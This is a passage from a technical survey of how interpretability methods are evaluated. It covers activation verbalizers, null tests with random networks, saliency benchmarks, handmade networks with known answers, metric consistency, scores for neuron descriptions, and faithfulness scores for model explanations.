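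Some newer methods don't use an SAE. They copy activations from the language model being studied (the target) into a second language model (the verbalizer), then prompt the verbalizer with a question about them. Patchscopes usually copies the activations for one token and needs no training if the target and verbalizer are the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies the activations for all tokens and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

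Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both on questions that earlier work had used. The questions cover six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the text and the question directly to an ordinary copy of the same language model, without any activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

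| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Activations for one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | Activations for all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text-only baseline | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither LIT nor Patchscopes beat the text-only baseline on average, even though Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. LIT did beat the baseline on some kinds of question. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, LIT scored 0.84 with Llama against the baseline's 0.76, but with Ministral it scored 0.78 against 0.83.

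The text-only baseline serves the same purpose as the edge detector in tests of attribution maps. If the baseline passes a test, that test can't show that a description contains information about the target's activations. LIT does need the activations, because it isn't given the text, but it may only be recovering the text from them and then answering from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues showed that this is possible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the sometimes imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model with the question. The average score was again 0.64. This doesn't prove that LIT works the same way, but its score on this test is no evidence that it does more.

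They also designed a task in which the target and the verbalizer knew different things. The verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge instead of the target's. Ordinary fact questions can't reveal this error and may even reward it. If the target wrongly associates a footballer with tennis, a faithful description of its activations would mention tennis and be marked wrong. A verbalizer that recognized the name and ignored everything else the target had computed would answer "football" and be marked correct.

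## Benchmark designs that resist inflation

A benchmark can include comparisons like the text-only baseline from the start. It can also control how researchers process their maps, use networks whose workings they already know, or check the score itself. Each defence stops only some kinds of inflation.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher first chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, for example the correlation between attributions and the effects of removing features. The next step is to make $B$ randomized versions of the network, run the same explanation method on each and compute the same statistic. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the value for the trained network and $T_b$ the value for random network $b$, the p-value is

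$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them reaches the trained network's value, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one does. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator guarantees that a network without the mechanism passes at the 5% level at most 5% of the time, however few random networks are used.

The paper applied the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations to predict some property. With 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers still preserve much of the information about which words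 are present, and a probe needs little more to learn that "superb" indicates a positive sentence.

The choice of null model determines what a comparison can show. To test whether Pythia-160M represents geography, researchers predicted the coordinates of places from their names. They randomized the layers but kept the trained token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers did clearly better. If the researchers had also randomized the embeddings, the trained network would have easily outperformed the random one at the first step, and its later layers might have been credited with that advantage. The frozen baselines for sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to parts of the explanation method instead of the network.

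Testing many layers requires more random networks. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. The usual correction for testing all 12 layers of BERT divides 0.05 by 12, which gives 0.0042, so no layer can pass with fewer than 239 random networks.

### When the gap to the null grows

An invented example shows how null models help to judge a cosmetic step. Suppose the step raises a trained network's score from 0.60 to 0.75. Before the step, random networks averaged 0.50. Two outcomes are possible, among others:

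| | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random networks | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

In case A, post-processing raises the random networks' scores just as much, so the gain is not evidence of insight into the model. In case B, nearly all of the gain depends on the trained network. The comparison is fair only if the random networks are post-processed and tuned the same way. A researcher who tried 20 blur widths on the trained network and kept the best needs to do the same for each random network.

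The spread of the null scores also matters. If random networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.10 between their average and the trained network's score is two standard deviations. If a blur reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the same gap is five standard deviations, which makes the trained network easier to tell from a random one.

A wider gap, as in case B, means that the score responds more strongly to what the map already contained. By the data processing inequality, the map can't have gained information about the model. The stronger response can be useful, as when a blur helped Integrated Gradients pick out the right photograph in a grid, but it can also come from contrast alone. For example, if a trained network's map is (4, 2, 2, 2) and the object covers the first two pixels, squaring the values raises the object's share from 0.60 to 0.71 without changing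 the ranking of the pixels. If the random networks' maps are pure noise, their average share is 0.50 both before and after squaring, so the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.21.

Null models catch steps that raise every map's score, but not steps, such as squaring, that exaggerate an existing difference. A second score that uses only ranks would catch the squaring.

The paper itself calls the test a low bar. If either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce an output, an explanation that names only one of them may beat every random network, whichever one it names.

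### Eye-fixation benchmarks and equal processing

If blurring raises scores, a benchmark could blur every method's maps. Researchers who predict eye movements have long dealt with this problem. Their models take a photograph and predict where people will look. The prediction is called a saliency map, but it doesn't explain a network. Benchmarks compare it with recorded fixations, the points where viewers' eyes came to rest.

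People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map with a bright centre scores well. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) calls this centre bias "surprisingly powerful" and notes that researchers have sometimes used it to boost a model's score without considering what was in the scene. Blurring a map can also raise the score of a model that is too confident about exact positions. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) therefore fitted a centre bias and a blur to every model before comparing them.

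Adding the same centre bias to every model is not entirely fair because some already contain one, according to *Salient Object Detection* (2015), which covers the related task of finding the main object in a picture. Instead, the paper selected 1,000 images with little or no centre bias.

Also, no single treatment suits every score. The AUC is the chance that a map gives a fixated location a higher value than a location chosen at random. The shuffled AUC draws the comparison locations from the general centre bias, so a bright centre no longer helps. *DeepGaze II* (2016) submitted two sets of maps to the MIT saliency benchmark, one with a centre bias and one without.

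Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, traced the difficulty to the habit of treating a model and its map as the same thing. They define a model as a probability distribution $p$ over where a fixation will fall. A map is then the best answer to one particular score $M$, given what the model predicts:

$$s_M=\arg\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\big[M(s;D)\big],$$

where $D$ is a set of fixations drawn from $p$. They worked out this map for the common scores. For the AUC it is $p$ itself, or any map that puts the pixels in the same order. For the shuffled AUC it is $p$ divided by the centre bias. Another score, NSS, standardizes the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and averages its values at the fixated pixels. Its best map is again $p$. The correlation score CC compares the map with a blurred picture of the recorded fixations, so its best map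 is approximately $p$ with the same blur.

A row of five pixels shows how much this matters. Suppose every viewer looks at the middle pixel, the model knows this, and the benchmark blurs the recorded fixations to (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) before computing CC:

| Map submitted | NSS | CC |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | 1.6 | 1.00 |

Both maps come from the same perfect model. Blurring raises one score and lowers the other, and neither change reflects a better or worse prediction.

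Kümmerer and colleagues then compared six models on MIT1003, a collection of 1,003 photographs with the fixations of 15 people. With the original maps, the models' ranking depended on the score. When they computed each score on the map derived for it, all seven scores gave the same ranking, with DeepGaze II first.

Blurring had a different effect on AIM, one of the weaker models. AIM got a better NSS with the blurred map than with the map derived for NSS, which should be impossible if its predictions are right. Kümmerer and colleagues explain that the blur improved the predictions themselves. The effect disappeared for the better models. So once each score has its own map, a further gain from blurring indicates an error in the model rather than a mismatch with the score.

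Explanation benchmarks can copy only part of this, because the derivation needs a model that gives probabilities for something observable, and an attribution map does not. Infidelity comes closest because it treats a map as a forecast of output changes. A benchmark could let each method rescale its maps to give the best forecast, which would turn the doubled map (4, −6) from the earlier example back into the exact (2, −3). For other scores, it could offer every method the same sign treatments and blur widths, choose the best setting for each method on separate images, and report the result with that setting. Nobody would then gain from finding a favourable setting first.

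Giving every method the same post-processing options doesn't fix a flawed score. If squaring inflates the score, some methods will still gain more from it than others. Scoring an edge detector with the same options would show how much of the new scores requires a model at all. VMAF NEG takes the opposite approach and doesn't count gains from enhancement.

### Networks built to have a known answer

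Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand so that they knew which pixels it used. Training a network on artificial images doesn't guarantee that knowledge. In one trial, objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that assumed both mattered would have penalized an attribution map for correctly ignoring the centre.

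The handmade network looks at patches of several colours on a plain background and decides which patch colour covers the most pixels. It recognizes an exact brightness $N$ with a few ReLUs:

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big),\qquad I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

For whole-number brightness values, $I_{>i}$ is 1 above $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_5$ is 1 only at a brightness of 5. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match, and later layers count such pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard network. Every patch pixel matters equally. Pixels in the chosen class's colour raise its probability, and those in other patch colours lower it.

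Zhang and colleagues scored maps by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average strength of the relevant pixels after scaling the map to a maximum of 1. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5.

Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a method that divides the output among the features, passed when signs were ignored but failed when positive and negative pixels were tested separately. Without known answers, a researcher might have dropped the signs, seen a higher score and concluded that the map had improved. With them, the researcher can see that DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got their direction wrong, and that taking absolute values only hides this error.

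A known answer can also test other scores. In some versions of the network, extra units respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the counts at random, much as an ordinary network may react unpredictably to damaged images. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by F1 and by three scores that alter pixels. Sensitivity-N, the least familiar of these, checks whether the summed attributions of a set of pixels track the change in output when those pixels disappear. The table shows the rank correlations with the true ranking:

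| Score | Unpredictable reactions | No unpredictable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the disturbance, the insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the true one. Even without it, the agreement was only moderate.

Cosmetic steps can still change the F1 score. Suppose four relevant pixels have attributions of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and four background pixels have 0.25 each. The F1 score is 0.67. Squaring the attributions lowers it to 0.58, because recall falls by more than precision rises. Setting everything above 0.3 to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a perfect score. This cut-off is a real improvement on a handmade network where all the relevant pixels matter equally, but on an ordinary network it would erase true differences between them. Tuning a method on handmade networks can therefore fit it to the form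 of their answers without making it better at finding those answers.

Applying these results to ordinary networks requires care. Zhang and colleagues use failures as counterexamples. If a method is supposed to work for all networks of a certain kind, one failure disproves that, but a pass doesn't show that the method works on the others. Even a failure may have an unusual cause. The detector for a brightness of 5 rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 5 and is back at 0 by 6, out of 256 levels. Trained networks seldom respond so abruptly, so this could be an unfairly hard test for methods that rely on gradients. The dependence on a baseline is more likely to carry over, because Integrated Gradients needs a baseline for every network.

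Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and that they didn't study transformers. They looked for the same problems in VGG-16 and found, for instance, that DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows which pixels VGG-16 really uses.

A compromise is to train a network normally but control part of the answer. DiFull does this by cutting the connections from some of the photographs. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants a shortcut word in the training data, verifies that the trained classifier relies on it, and then checks whether the maps rank the word near the top. Zhang and colleagues' trial showed why the verification is essential. Results from such networks should transfer better, but the correct answer is known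 only for the planted part.

### Whether a score ranks methods consistently

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the score ranks the methods identically on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

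They tested four attribution methods and a Sobel filter on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two of the scores average the drop in class probability while 100 pixels disappear, starting with either the most or the least important. The third, called faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with that pixel's attribution. These are the alphas, with the filler in brackets:

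| Score | With Sobel (average colour) | With Sobel (random colours) | Without Sobel (average colour) | Without Sobel (random colours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value comes near 0.65, so average scores are a poor guide to which method will produce the better map of the next image. Some of the inconsistency may be real, because one method could be better on frogs and another on trucks, but the average would still mislead someone who has to rely on a single map.

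Consistency doesn't make a score valid either, because a score that wrongly ranked an edge detector high on every image would still be consistent. Including the Sobel filter raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because the score ranked the filter low on most images. When the least important pixels were removed first, the filter wrongly ranked among the best methods, even though it ignores the network.

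Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores with one another across images. For SHAP maps, the correlation between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first was 0.77. A large drop in the network's confidence is good in the first case and bad in the second, so SHAP usually did badly by one score on images where it did well by the other. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence easily on some images whichever pixels go first, so each score partly measures the image rather than the map.

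They studied one network and present their results as a warning rather than a general law. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and changes the classifier's training to make the rankings more reliable. This may produce a steadier benchmark, but its rankings would apply to classifiers trained that way.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

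Scores for written descriptions of neurons need different checks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) starts with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

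| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. The problem with recall matters in practice because evaluations that show people only the pictures that activate a neuron most, and ask whether the description fits, measure only recall.

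The researchers turned this into two tests. The missing-label test starts with the correct concept and randomly deletes half of its labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-label test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. In both cases, a sound score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, across eight settings with image and language models:

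| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half of the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |

To pass, a score had to exceed 90% on both tests, in these experiments and in simulations with ideal neurons. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

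The failure of balanced accuracy affects the automated interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders. The detection score described earlier is a form of balanced accuracy because it uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits those passages and just as many others. Half of the passages that fit the description don't activate the feature, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 50 inactive passages in a typical test will rarely include one that fits the description. Rare features can therefore get excellent detection scores with descriptions that are far too broad.

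Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons whose meaning they knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Sampling half of the inputs from the top activations lowered its result to 0.66.

They consider the two tests necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The tests also can't show whether the network uses a feature, so even the five scores that pass can be high for word features in a random network.

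### Edited models and written reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in plain text, and several scores are meant to measure whether these explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested such scores by editing facts stored in models. One model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first model and an unfaithful one for the second, although it is just as fluent as "She is a lawyer."

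Their measure, Causal Diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a score prefers the faithful explanation, with half a point for a tie. Random scores get 0.5. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order:

| Score | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
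| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Filler Tokens replaces the model's reasoning with dots and measures how far its confidence in the answer falls. Early Answering cuts the reasoning off after the first third. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. It could hardly distinguish between the two explanations in a pair here, because both lead to the same answer.

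Filler Tokens was the best score overall and the only one to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Its success depended on measuring the size of the drop. On fact-checking with Qwen, it got 0.83, while a version that recorded only whether the answer changed got 0.50.

These results depend on whether the edits worked. A successfully edited model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. The edited models nearly always did so for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. A low value on analogies, such as CC-SHAP's 0.32, may therefore reflect a failed edit rather than a flaw in the metric.

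The main experiments made the edits by writing the new fact into the prompt, which creates a possible shortcut. The faithful explanation repeats that fact, so a simple count of shared words might also score it higher. Adding this count to the table would show how much of Filler Tokens' success goes beyond repetition. Zaman and Srivastava also tried editing the weights. The results differed significantly only on fact-checking, where the weight edits worked much less well, so the comparison does not rule out the shortcut.

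### Reporting rules and their limits

The remaining defence is disclosure. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Its second item covers cosmetic steps: authors should say whether they used absolute values, normalized, clipped, smoothed or thresholded the attributions, or changed the colours. They should also report the exact output being explained, the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds, and the result of at least one randomization test, one faithfulness score and one stability score.

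This item leaves a gap because it covers steps taken before visualization, whereas only processing done before scoring can change a score. A paper could describe its figures in full without mentioning what it did to the numbers. The worked example for an image classifier notes that Integrated Gradients passed the randomization test but omits whether the maps kept their signs, which decided the result in the original dispute. The checklist is a proposal that no community has adopted as a standard, so it could still be revised to require a description of every step between the method's raw output and each reported number.

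Full disclosure would expose a blur, a dropped sign or an unusual filler, since readers could repeat the scoring without that step. It would do much less to prevent selective reporting. If a new method is no better than an old one and a researcher tries ten independent scores at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is about 40%. The checklist requires only one faithfulness score, so the researcher can leave out the other nine. Disclosure also can't make a score valid. Even if a paper states that its explainer was trained on deletion and insertion, readers won't know how much of the gain comes from flaws in those scores.

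Held-out scores address both problems. The benchmark's organizers, rather than the method's developers, choose a score that was not used to develop the method. In the comparison of trained explainers, ROAD was the held-out score, and one method's lead disappeared under it. The held-out score should have different weaknesses from the original one. Maps that outline the object score better on two deletion tests even if the tests use different fillers, but an outline does not improve the score when the test uses a network with a planted shortcut.

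Even a hidden score becomes less reliable with use, because every submission reveals something about it. By Russo and Zou's bound, picking the best of 100 equally good submissions can add up to about 0.03 to a score with a standard error of 0.01. Organizers can limit this inflation by restricting the number of submissions, or by replacing the hidden images before developers have tuned the leading methods to them.
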